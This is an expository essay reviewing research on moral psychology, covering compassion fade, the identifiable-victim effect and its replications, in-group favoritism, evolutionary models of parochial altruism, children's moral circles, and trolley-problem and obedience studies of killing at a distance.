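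A second experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the number of lives saved fixed. People judged a clean water project that would save 4,500 refugees more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They seem to have responded to the proportion saved. A later replication by Ziano and colleagues (2021) raised doubts about this finding, so it is weak evidence by itself.

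Under psychophysical numbing, concern still grows with the number of victims, but more and more slowly. *Compassion fade* is the stronger claim that sympathy or giving falls as the number rises. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic, Mayorga and Peters reported that the decline may begin with the second child. They also found that describing several children as a single unit could reverse it. If compassion fade is real and general, a charity that truthfully says eight children are ill could raise less than one that mentions only one of them.

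In "If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act" (2007), the psychologist Paul Slovic asks why governments and publics have repeatedly done so little about genocide, including the killing of some 800,000 people in Rwanda in about a hundred days. He argues that people act on large dangers only when they feel something about them, and that statistics of mass death produce little feeling. He concludes that we cannot rely on moral intuition in such cases, and that law and institutions should oblige governments to respond.

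The recommendation seems sensible whether or not the psychology is right. The argument has a large gap as an explanation of what governments did. Officials who declined to send troops to Rwanda had strategic interests and feared casualties among their own soldiers, and they might have made the same decision if 800 people had been dying. We cannot determine from laboratory studies of donations how much of their inaction came from numbing.

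Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, question whether large groups fail to arouse feeling. They suspected that people expect the needs of a large group to be overwhelming and protect themselves by suppressing their emotions in advance. In their first experiment, only participants who expected to be asked for money felt less sympathy for a group of children than for one child. In a second, the drop in sympathy appeared only in people skilled at controlling their emotions. In a third, it appeared when the researchers told participants to hold back their feelings, but not when they told them to let the feelings come.

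On this account, people turn away from a large group because they register that it needs more. This would count against the idea that our emotions cannot respond to more than a handful of people, since the response apparently occurs when responding demands nothing of us. It would also suggest that an appeal might work better by making the request small and clear than by making the victims more vivid. However, the evidence comes from three experiments by one team, and the account presupposes a drop in sympathy that larger studies have had trouble finding.

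### One child with a face

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the death of a particular person arouses anxiety, guilt and awe, but that "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) illustrates the point with Jessica McClure, a small child who fell into a well in Texas. The public sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein think the same money might have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

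The *identifiable-victim effect* is the tendency to give more to an identified person than to unidentified or statistical victims. It is hard to isolate because a name or photograph also conveys information, such as the person's sex, age or looks, that may affect how much a donor gives. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen. In their laboratory experiment, students who had kept a $10 stake could share it with an anonymous student who had lost one. They gave an average of $3.42 if they had already drawn the other student's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it.

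A field experiment in Pittsburgh used the same idea. The researchers paid people $5 for completing an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it would choose one later. Donors did not learn which family in either case. They gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

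Later experiments described the person in need in more detail. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, let people give up to $5 of their earnings to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about food shortages affecting millions gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average to $1.43. Many charities and writers took this to mean that statistics reduce giving.

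To separate the effect of identifying victims from the effect of their number, Kogut and Ritov (2005) told a little over a hundred Israeli students about either one sick child or eight. Some students also received the children's names, ages and a photograph. The drug cost the same in total for one child as for eight, so a contribution to the group could do eight times as much good. The identifying details raised contributions for the single child but not for the group. Psychologists call the preference for one victim over several the *singularity effect*.

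These famous results have not held up well. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only .05 between identifying a victim and helping, which would account for a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people help. They thought the effect was stronger in favorable cases, such as a photograph of a single poor child. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalyzed the same experiments to allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and not null ones. They estimated a correlation of .002, and the data were about fifteen times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

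Maier and colleagues (2024) also ran a new version of the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as a failed replication, with an estimated effect of 0.000. However, participants in the new version made decisions about imaginary money, whereas the original participants gave away cash they had just earned.

Researchers who repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment online in 2019 with 2,003 Americans also found no advantage for an identified child, a single child or a single identified child. Participants did not report more distress or sympathy for one child than for eight, either. The donations were again imaginary and could not exceed $5, and many participants chose the maximum, which may have hidden some differences. Still, the experiment could detect an effect, since participants offered less and felt less when the researchers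 described the children as Russian.

The largest recent test used real money. In *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (2024), Vu, Molho and colleagues tested whether people give to identified children out of concern or to avoid feeling guilty. They registered their predictions in advance and ran two experiments with a total of 3,671 participants. In the first, participants could choose 60 pence for themselves and 10 for a poor child, or 50 pence each. As in Small and Loewenstein's studies, the researchers had either already picked the child or would pick one afterwards.

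Participants were about as likely to choose the equal split when the researchers had already picked the child (93 percent) as when they had not (92 percent), though with almost everyone being generous, there was little room for an increase. Other participants had to click a button to find out which option was better for the child. More than half did not click, and among those for whom the selfish option was worse for the child, only about 60 percent chose the generous one. This lower rate suggests that some people give only when they cannot avoid knowing what their choice will do. But people were no more likely to avoid the information when the child was already selected, so guilt did not produce an identifiable-victim effect either. The second experiment gave the child's name, age and photograph, and identified children still received no more.

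Results from ordinary fundraising are mixed. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) mailed appeals to 25,797 past donors to a Danish charity. Letters about one identified victim did not raise significantly more money than letters about statistical victims. Slovic and colleagues (2017) found that the number of daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose about a hundredfold in the week after newspapers printed the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a small boy who had drowned on the way to Europe. Most of the increase had disappeared within six weeks.

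The Kurdi photograph shows that one death can set off a surge of giving, as Jessica McClure's accident did. It is weaker evidence that identifying a victim increases giving by itself. The picture came with enormous news coverage and a political argument about refugees, and people may give when everyone around them is talking about a cause. For each such child, thousands of others have had their photographs published with no noticeable effect. Experiments with random assignment avoid this selection problem, and the large ones find that identifying a victim has little or no effect.

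### What a poor grasp of number can explain

The failed replications are only partly good news about human sympathy. If people do not prefer one named child to eight, that casts doubt on the singularity effect. But the Americans in the online replication were willing to give about $3 whether their money would help save one child or eight. The experiment therefore found scope insensitivity rather than compassion fade, and the bird surveys and the studies of forests and coastlines also point to scope insensitivity.

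A general weakness with numbers could explain much of this insensitivity, so it may not need an explanation in terms of morality that evolved in small groups. Dehaene and colleagues (2008), in *Log or Linear?*, asked the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling, to place quantities along a line. The Mundurucu spaced the small numbers widely and crowded the large ones together, so that equal ratios took up equal distances. Educated Western adults spaced written numbers evenly, but they too crowded the larger quantities when they had to judge them without counting.

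Suppose that the value of saving birds follows the same rule, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and that saving a single bird is worth nothing. If 2,000 birds are worth $80, then 200,000 should be worth about $128. The exponent is then 0.10, which is above the result from the mall averages and close to several others in the table. The starting point is arbitrary, so the agreement may be luck. Still, a curve can be nearly as flat as the ones researchers have found without any special indifference to large-scale suffering.

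Natural selection presumably shaped our rough sense of quantity, as it did that of many other animals. But this sense is not a moral adaptation, because we use it to judge fruit, distances and rival groups as well as people in need. Hsee's dinner sets are further evidence that our trouble with quantity is not specifically moral, since people have no moral feelings about dishes. People also handle large numbers well when they know the price of each unit. A buyer who knows the price of one pen can easily work out the price of a thousand, but the shoppers in Atlanta had no idea of the price of one duck.

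The general explanation, poor number sense, does not account for two findings. Anyone can tell one child from two, so if sympathy really does fall when a second child is added, the fall would need another cause. Cameron and Payne found that sympathy for a group depends on whether people expect to be asked for money. These two findings would best support a specifically moral mechanism, but they also most need repeating with larger samples.

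Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people to value the same quantities of different things, such as lives saved, trees planted and plates in a box, without giving a unit price for any of them. If the exponent for lives were consistently lower than the others, moral feeling would need an explanation of its own. Meanwhile, a charity that wants donors to notice the difference between one child and eight has more reason to show them both cases side by side, with the cost of helping each child, than to look for a more moving photograph.

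## Is concern for outsiders naturally narrow?

The Americans who offered as much to help one sick child as to help eight offered less when the children were Russian. Many evolutionary accounts would predict this, because they hold that our ancestors helped members of their own group and fought everyone else. Good evidence shows that people favor their own group, though often by a small margin. The evidence that they are hostile to outsiders by default is much weaker.

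### Favoritism without hostility

*Parochial concern* means giving more weight to members of one's own group than to outsiders. Someone who gives a cousin $20 and a stranger $5 shows parochial concern but does the stranger no harm. Hostility means wanting the stranger to be worse off, and perhaps paying to make that happen. Researchers often use the term *parochial altruism* to cover both. Everett, Faber and colleagues define it as cooperation within a group together with a tendency to reject or even harm outsiders (*Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism*, 2015).

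Experimenters can tell favoritism toward insiders from hostility toward outsiders by including a partner whose group nobody mentions. Suppose people give $6 to an insider and $4 to an outsider. If they also give $4 to the unidentified partner, they are favoring insiders. If they give the unidentified partner $6, they are withholding money from outsiders specifically. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* lists several survey measures, including whether people would accept an outsider as a neighbor or an in-law, and how much they trust people from other regions and countries. A person's answers can differ across these measures, since someone might trust foreigners in business but not want one as an in-law.

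In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel tried to find the minimum conditions under which people favor their own group. He and his colleagues divided people into groups with no history and nothing to compete for, then asked each person to split money between two others, identified only by their group. Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, describes versions that grouped people by whether they had overestimated the number of dots on a display, or by a coin toss. People still favored their own group. Some of Tajfel's subjects seemed to be motivated more by rivalry than by kindness, because they accepted less money for their group in order to put it further ahead of the other.

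People favor their own group even when an experimenter has just invented the groups, so they cannot have learned beforehand to dislike the other one. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, concludes from such results, which also appear early in childhood, that humans are strongly predisposed to favor their own group. But even a small child has experience of families, teams and classes, and may have learned from it that group membership matters. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, asks why theorists who accept that culture shapes morality do not consider that morality's origin might be entirely cultural. The setting also affects the bias. According to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, it grows when people think they chose their group or share its fate, and shrinks when researchers emphasize equality.

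### How large is the preference?

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined 212 results from experiments on cooperation and found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63 percent of people paired with an insider cooperate more than the average person paired with an outsider. That figure would be 50 percent if group made no difference. The gap was 0.19 standard deviations in games where one person divided money and the other could not respond, and 0.42 in games where each player's earnings depended on what both did. Part of the preference therefore seems to come from expecting insiders to cooperate too, rather than from caring about them more.

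*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether 18,411 people cooperated more with compatriots than with others. Each person made 12 decisions in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. They had ten units of mostly imaginary money and could give any number of them to a partner, who would receive double and had the same choice. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unstated nationality. People gave compatriots more in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. But the difference was only about 0.29 units out of ten, or 0.22 standard deviations. It was no larger when participants expected their choices to appear online under a pseudonym, so a wish for a good reputation at home does not seem to explain it. The results also fit a motive to favor compatriots better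 than a motive to penalize foreigners.

These participants were all internet users in modern states. Romano and colleagues note that earlier studies of less industrialized societies found more variation in favoritism, although those studies often used different games.

If favoritism toward one's own group and hostility toward outsiders were one disposition, people should also compete harder against outsiders. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, expected to find this in 51 countries and found the opposite. In their game, one player could spend money to try to seize another player's money, and the second player could spend money to defend it. Both players lost whatever they spent. Participants spent more on both attack and defense when the opponent was a compatriot. In Kenya, the researchers repeated the game with 552 people from several ethnic groups,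 including the Luo and the Kikuyu, who have a history of violent conflict. Participants again spent more on defense against members of their own group, but their spending on attack did not differ significantly between opponents from their own group and from other groups.

In another experiment, British participants trusted compatriots with more money than foreigners in one game. In a second game, where they could attack other players to take their money, they put more effort into attacking compatriots than foreigners. The size of one tendency did not predict the size of the other. An online contest over small sums is very different from a raid, but it did give participants an opportunity to take money from foreigners.

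### Friends, compatriots and the rest of the world

Games between online strangers leave out the people we tend to favor most. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) included them in a survey of 63,788 people in 60 countries, reported in *Universalism*. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living, keeping none for themselves. Some questions paired a stranger from the respondent's country with a relative, a friend, a neighbor, or someone of the same religion or ethnicity. Another question paired a compatriot with a person from anywhere in the world.

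On average, the closer person got about 63 percent. Half of all the decisions were equal splits, and 15 percent gave the closer person everything. Cappelen and colleagues interpret such answers with a simple model. Let G be the weight someone gives to the welfare of the closer person and S the weight they give to the stranger's. If the value of money to each recipient rises with its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, the best share for the closer person is

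share = G / (G + S)

If the closer person receives 63.4 percent of the money, the formula counts the stranger about 58 percent as much as the closer person (36.6/63.4). It measures how evenly people spread their concern, not how much they have, so someone who cares very little about anybody can still score as a perfect universalist. It also can't distinguish favoritism toward the closer person from hostility toward the stranger, because every dollar withheld from the stranger goes to the closer person.

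National averages varied widely. The more distant person got about 26 percent in China, India and Israel but 46 percent in Ethiopia, or weights of roughly 0.35 and 0.85. People in richer countries and in countries with a history of tight kinship networks were, if anything, slightly less universalist. Still, country accounted for only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals.

Half the respondents were asked what would be morally right, and the closer person's share was only 0.6 percentage points lower than among the other half. Most people who favor their friends and family apparently do not regard it as a lapse, so their favoritism is not obviously a failure by the moral standard. However, a quick answer on the telephone may differ from the view someone would hold after reflection.

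The survey has weaknesses as a guide to conduct. People who divided the money equally were only about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave everything to the closer person. Cappelen and colleagues also reversed the answers of 6.8 percent of respondents, who seemed to have confused the two recipients, though most results were similar without this correction. In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchene criticize an earlier American version of the questions, which told respondents to imagine a foreigner with an American income. Americans given that instruction may not picture anyone from Uganda, in which case their answers would reveal little about how they regard the world's poor.

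### A model in which war favors generosity

An evolutionary explanation of parochial concern must show why selection would favor people who take risks for others in their group. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, offer an explanation in which generosity and hostility depend on each other. Their computer simulation has 20 groups, each with 26 members of one generation. People can be altruists, who benefit their group at a loss to themselves, parochials, who are hostile to other groups, both, or neither. Only those who are both will fight.

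Altruists do badly within a group. Each contributor gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, shared among all 26 members. The contributor gets back less than 0.001 and so loses more than 0.009. If everyone contributes, everyone gains, but anyone who stops contributing gains more. Parochials also do badly, because only tolerant people benefit from peaceful dealings with other groups.

Contact between groups can reverse this. The probability that an encounter is peaceful is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by the tolerant share of the other. If half of each group is tolerant, three encounters in four are hostile. A hostile encounter can lead to war only when the sides are unequal. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are fighters, the chance of war is the difference, 20 percent. In a war, the stronger side wins 60 percent of the time and otherwise draws, and 14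 percent of the fighters on both sides die. A defeated group also loses half of its survivors, and the winners' children take their places.

Each fighter would leave more descendants by staying at home. But groups with many fighters tend to win, so the benefits of their victories go disproportionately to other fighters. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes the simulation, which begins with no altruists or parochials. Mutation introduces both, and the population then spends most of its time near one of two states.

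| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
| Both altruistic and parochial | 4% | about two-thirds |
| Encounters that are hostile | 24% | about three-quarters |

A population can move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Frequent killing then keeps it warlike, with 3.6 percent of the population dying in war each generation. Larger groups and more migration make groups more alike, which reduces both war and parochial altruism.

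Choi and Bowles claim to show only what could have happened. They say that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism. The model also leaves out reputation and repeated exchange, through which generosity can benefit the giver even without war. The peaceful people in the model are tolerant but selfish, whereas real people often help insiders while also dealing peacefully with outsiders.

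The British experiment found no link between favoritism and hostility, but this is not decisive evidence against the model. Parents in the simulation pass on the two traits separately, so both can be common in a population without the most generous people being the most hostile.

### Did ancestral groups fight often enough?

Choi and Bowles cite an estimate, based on archaeology and studies of recent societies, that war killed more than three times as many people as their model requires. They mention a battle between two alliances of Aboriginal Australians that involved about 700 fighters. They also argue that the unstable climate of the late Pleistocene, which ended about 10,000 years ago, would have caused shortages, which are among the conditions most closely associated with war among foragers.

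The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that attacking another group may have become worthwhile only when people had herds, crops or other concentrated resources to steal. Archaeologists have not found signs of widespread fighting between groups before then. This is weak evidence of peace, since few skeletons survive from the period and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. But many of the warlike societies often cited in these debates farmed or kept animals, so they are poor evidence about Pleistocene foragers.

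The Ache and Hadza foragers whom Hill and colleagues interviewed had dealings with hundreds of people outside their own bands. Choi and Bowles's model has twenty groups of about 78 people each, counting all ages. They chose the total, about 1,560, to match the size of a single people with a common language. The simulated wars are therefore between neighbors like those the Ache and Hadza visit. The model lets a quarter of each generation move to another group, so marriage between groups is not in itself an objection. But its parochials are just as willing to attack a group where their brothers and sisters now live as any other.

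The anthropologists Anne Pisor and Martin Surbeck (2018) think that researchers have paid too much attention to conflict and too little to the benefits of tolerance. When food fails in one valley but not in the next, a family with friends there can still eat. Scarcity could therefore have encouraged mutual aid as well as war. Choi and Bowles themselves note that groups on good terms could trade, share risks and use land that would otherwise have been an empty buffer between enemies.

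A death rate of 3.6 percent per generation is a modest requirement, and some ancestral populations may well have met it, but it is much less certain that most did so for long enough to shape the species. If Singh and Glowacki are right that some foragers lived in villages of a thousand, the size of those groups would have worked against the process, although people living beside a rich fishery would also have had more to fight over. The war hypothesis is a reasonable explanation of how people could have become both generous and hostile, but the historical evidence is too uncertain to establish that hostility to outsiders is our natural condition.

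### What young children think people owe strangers

*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the youngest children have, in several respects, the widest moral concern. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern naturally began with the family and widened as people learned to reason.

In one study, children aged five to ten heard stories about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger was nearby. The researchers asked whether that person had to help. In all five countries studied, younger children generally thought everyone had to help, including strangers. Older children in the United States and Germany thought only parents did. In India and Japan, older children mostly continued to hold friends and strangers responsible, and in Uganda they were even more likely to do so than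 younger children. Since this judgment does not narrow with age everywhere, culture probably explains much of the narrowing in the United States and Germany.

Physical distance has a similar effect, at least in the United States. Children aged about five to seven were more likely than older children and adults to say that a bystander must help an adult in need, whether near or far away. These younger children talked about how bad the situation was, and one said the person "might have broken her leg." Older children more often said that people can choose what to do.

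The largest age differences concern animals. American children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs over one person, and ten pigs over one person, whereas adults would save one person over even 100 dogs or pigs. Researchers have found similar results in Poland and Spain. In another study, ten-year-olds put fewer animals and more people at the center of their moral circle than four-year-olds did.

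The breadth of young children's concern need not be innate. Marshall and colleagues suggest that parents and teachers may tell small children simply to be kind to everyone and leave the exceptions for later. Young children may also not understand that time and money spent on one person are unavailable for another, or how hard it is to reach someone on the other side of the world. The stories about strangers and distance did not ask them to choose between two people in need. Children of the same age can believe that anyone should help a hungry stranger and still give a teammate the bigger share. When researchers assign four- to seven-year-olds to groups at random, the children soon favor their own group and may even feel more obliged to its members.

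Saying that someone ought to help is also different from helping. Toddlers readily help people they do not know, and some studies find that children become choosier about whom they help as they grow. Others find that older children give more stickers to strangers and are more willing to give up something of their own to correct an unfair division. Marshall and colleagues consider the evidence on behavior too mixed for a firm conclusion. A child can say that a bystander must help without giving anything up, which is not true of sharing stickers, so an older child may expect less of strangers than a younger one does and still give them more.

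## Why does killing at a distance feel different from killing by hand?

Everywhere psychologists have looked, people care about how a killer kills a stranger. This concern seems to vary less from country to country than opinions about whether a bystander must help a stranger, which vary a good deal.

Most of the evidence comes from the *trolley problem*, a pair of imaginary cases that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five railway workers. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the *footbridge* case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge, so that his body stops the trolley. Most people approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

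### Taking the footbridge case apart

The two cases differ in several ways. In the footbridge case, the killer is close to the victim, touches him, uses muscular force on him and needs his body to stop the trolley. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) separated these features in *Pushing Moral Buttons* by writing four versions of the footbridge case. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, who each read one version and rated how acceptable the killing was on a nine-point scale.

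| How the killer makes the man fall | Close to him | Touches him | Uses muscular force on him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch far away | No | No | No |

In one study, people judged the act of killing one man to save five others, either by pushing him off a footbridge or by using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Their judgments did not differ significantly between a nearby switch and a distant one, or between pushing with the hands and pushing with a pole. But they judged using the pole significantly worse than using the nearby switch, by 0.40 standard deviations. Greene and colleagues attribute this difference to *personal force*, which is present when the force that strikes the victim comes from the killer's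 own muscles. Shooting someone does not involve personal force, because an explosion drives the bullet.

In a second experiment, a speedboat had to lose a passenger to rescue five drowning swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), pushing the passenger out by hand scored 2.28, pushing with an oar scored 2.33, and accelerating so that the passenger fell off the back scored 3.3.

Greene and colleagues asked people what they would expect to happen in real life, because readers might have doubted that a man's body could stop a trolley. Personal force still mattered after the researchers adjusted for the answers.

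Personal force, meaning force from the killer's own muscles, mattered only when the killer harmed the victim on purpose. In one version, a man running across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch collides with someone and knocks that person off. People found this about as acceptable as cases without personal force. They disapproved more when the runner deliberately pushed the person out of his way. When Greene and colleagues reanalyzed 19 older dilemmas, personal force again mattered only for intended harm, though intention also had some effect without personal force.

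People are often surprised to learn that their judgments depend on muscular force. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), they tend to regard it as morally irrelevant. (Whether that makes the intuition an error is a question for a later section.)

### The evidence from 45 countries

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. Participants in all three clusters judged killing less acceptable when it involved personal force, by 0.27 to 0.59 standard deviations, or roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points on the nine-point scale.

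The finding that personal force matters mainly for intended harm held up well in Western countries but remained unsettled elsewhere. Bago and colleagues calculated how many times more probable the data would be if the effect existed than if it did not, and they required a ratio of 10. For the trolley cases, the ratio was 9.4 in the Southern cluster and 0.6 in the Eastern cluster. These clusters had 690 and 323 usable participants respectively in this part of the study, instead of the planned 1,800 each, so the results do not show that the pattern is absent in either cluster.

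The samples shrank because the main analysis excluded 80.6 percent of participants. More than half of all participants already knew about trolley problems, and many failed attention checks. The main result doesn't depend on these exclusions, since personal force still had an effect in every cluster when Bago and colleagues included everyone. A more serious limit is that their participants were mostly young, educated internet users, and none came from small hunter-gatherer societies. The result is therefore good evidence that the effect isn't just a Western habit of mind, but weaker evidence that all humans share it.

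### Does distance matter after all?

More recent work complicates the finding that closeness makes no difference. In *The closer you are, the more it hurts*, Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026) used interactive videos of the footbridge case, filmed from the killer's point of view. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that 261 people in the first study could push the victim, shoot him or pull a lever that opened a trapdoor. They were less willing to sacrifice him when the method brought them closer. Because the method changed along with the distance, this result cannot separate their effects.

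A second study of 46 people isolated the effect of distance by having everyone pull the same lever and changing only how far away the victim appeared. People were again less willing to kill when he looked close. In their abstract, Alfeo and colleagues are more cautious than the press report, writing that only large differences in perceived distance affected choices.

Alfeo and colleagues tested 46 people, a small sample to weigh against the earlier result. But the two studies may not conflict. Greene and colleagues told readers where the switch was and gave them a diagram, whereas Alfeo and colleagues changed how the victim looked on a screen. A victim who fills more of the screen is easier to see as a person, so the second study may have measured the effect of visibility rather than distance.

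### An inherited alarm or a learned aversion?

People and their primate ancestors have been hitting and strangling one another for a very long time. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene proposes that natural selection gave us a quick emotional response against this kind of violence. The response could have been useful in a small band, where attacking a campmate risked revenge and the loss of a food-sharing partner. Levers and missiles are too recent to have shaped it. A person who launches a missile encounters none of the cues that would trigger the response, so only slower reasoning about consequences can deter them.

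One difficulty is that killing from a distance is not new. Wooden spears, some probably made for throwing, date back at least 200,000 years. An alarm that didn't respond to thrown weapons would have missed a fairly common way to kill a neighbor. Greene and colleagues leave open whether throwing counts as personal force.

Cushman (2013) offers an explanation that relies on each person's own experience. He borrows a distinction from machine learning between two ways of choosing what to do. A *model-based* system works out the likely consequences of each action and compares them. A *model-free* system stores a single value for each action in each kind of situation, based on how well it turned out before. In a simple version, the stored value V changes after every experience according to

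new V = V + α × (r − V)

where r is how good or bad the result was and α is the speed of learning. Suppose a child starts with no feeling about pushing people, so V is 0. Each push leads to tears and a scolding, worth −10, and α is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after one push, −3.6 after two and about −8.9 after ten. By then the child dislikes pushing as such, without having to think about what will follow.

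In the footbridge case, the model-based system favors saving five people, while the stored value of pushing someone is strongly negative. Flipping a switch has rarely hurt anyone, so its stored value is near zero and nothing opposes saving the five. Similarly, a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing it after eating its fill, even though the action no longer serves its purpose.

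*Simulating Murder*, by Cushman, Gray and colleagues, tested people for this kind of aversion by asking them to carry out fake attacks. Participants hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), fired a disabled handgun in his face and smacked a lifelike doll against a table. Others watched someone else do this or made similar harmless movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The researchers measured how much the participants' blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of stress. Just before the action, constriction rose by an average of 75 units in those about to attack, 34 in those about to watch and 29 in those about to make a harmless movement.

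Participants who carried out the attacks reacted more strongly than those who watched, although everyone knew the attacks were fake. This suggests that they weren't upset only because they imagined an injury. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) found a similar difference using a questionnaire. People who would hate to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife tended to reject sacrificing one person to save many. People's distress at seeing a football player break his leg predicted their moral judgments much less well.

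These findings are good evidence that people dislike the act itself, apart from their sympathy for the victim. They do not show where the dislike came from, since a fake stabbing could also trigger an inherited aversion. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, adds that people dislike many actions without thinking them wrong, so a learned aversion cannot fully explain moral judgment. A medical student may dread making a first incision and still believe that surgery is morally acceptable.

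### How to tell the two explanations apart

The agreement across countries does not help much here, because pushing people ends badly on playgrounds everywhere. More useful tests would separate muscular force from familiarity:

- **Unusual pushing.** Cushman suggests comparing a shove with the hands to an equally forceful shove with the buttocks. If the aversion is learned, the shove with the hands should seem worse, because it is the usual way to hurt someone. An alarm that responds only to muscular force should treat them alike.
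- **Guns.** A trigger takes almost no effort and is new in evolutionary terms, but everyone knows what it does. Learning predicts a strong aversion to pulling it, and an alarm for violence by hand predicts a weak one. The fake attacks included a handgun, but the published analysis combined it with the hammer and the doll.
- **Upbringing.** People who have had different experiences with pushing should judge it differently if the aversion is learned. Ayars found little evidence on this point. It is also hard to test, because stored values depend on the situation, and a rugby player may learn only that pushing is fine during a match.

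The aversion to killing by hand may be partly innate and partly learned. Monkeys learn to fear snakes much more readily than flowers, and children may similarly be born ready to learn an aversion to violence by hand. If so, children should need only a few bad experiences to find pushing people unpleasant, but many more to find pulling a lever unpleasant, even if the lever hurt people just as often.

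Whether the aversion to killing by hand is inherited or learned affects whether experience can make a person feel the seriousness of a new weapon. If the alarm is inherited and fixed, experience with the weapon will not trigger it. If the aversion is learned, it formed in the person's own childhood, and someone who repeatedly sees what a lever does could come to dread the lever.

### From judging to doing

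Rating an imaginary killing is very different from hurting somebody. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes one attempt to study something closer to real action. In it, 119 people faced the switch case in a virtual world and 81.5 percent diverted the trolley, though all the participants knew that nobody would die.

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but participants believed they were causing him real pain. When he sat in another room, 65 percent of participants went all the way to 450 volts. The figure was 40 percent when he was in the same room and 30 percent when participants had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

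Each condition had only 40 participants, so these results are weak evidence that obedience falls steadily with closeness. The drop from 16 to 12 obedient participants in the final step, which added muscular force, could easily be chance. The larger drop came when the learner moved into the room. Milgram also ran the conditions at different times, and these participants were all men.

Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that the psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb reconsidered Milgram's results and ran a new experiment that avoided some of these problems. They randomly assigned 160 men and women to different room arrangements and stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. With the learner in another room, 70 of 80 participants obeyed every instruction. With the learner beside them, 57 of 80 (71 percent) still did. The experimenter's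 presence had a nearly equal effect in the opposite direction, with 69 of 80 obeying when he was in the room and 59 of 80 when he was not. Distance from the victim is therefore only part of the explanation, because people also find it hard to disappoint someone standing next to them.

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues studied killing more directly. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes their experiment, in which 317 students used a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs. (The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died.) Each student had ten ladybugs and had to kill at least two. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others watched and heard it over a video link. Those in the room with the machine killed fewer. Among the students on the video link, it made no significant difference whether they believed the machine was in the same building or across the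 country.

Everyone used the same killing machine, so personal force cannot explain the result. Distance in miles cannot explain it either. Whether people were in the room seems to have mattered. Still, a ladybug in a plastic capsule gives few signs of distress, and reluctance to kill a pretty insect may have little to do with reluctance to kill a person.

### People who kill by remote control

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* quotes the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who thought that it is hardest to hurt a person we touch and easiest to be cruel to someone we neither see nor hear. For most of the history of air warfare, greater distance meant seeing less of the target. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet could see a burning city but not the people in it. The crew of an armed drone may be thousands of miles away and still have a close view of the target.

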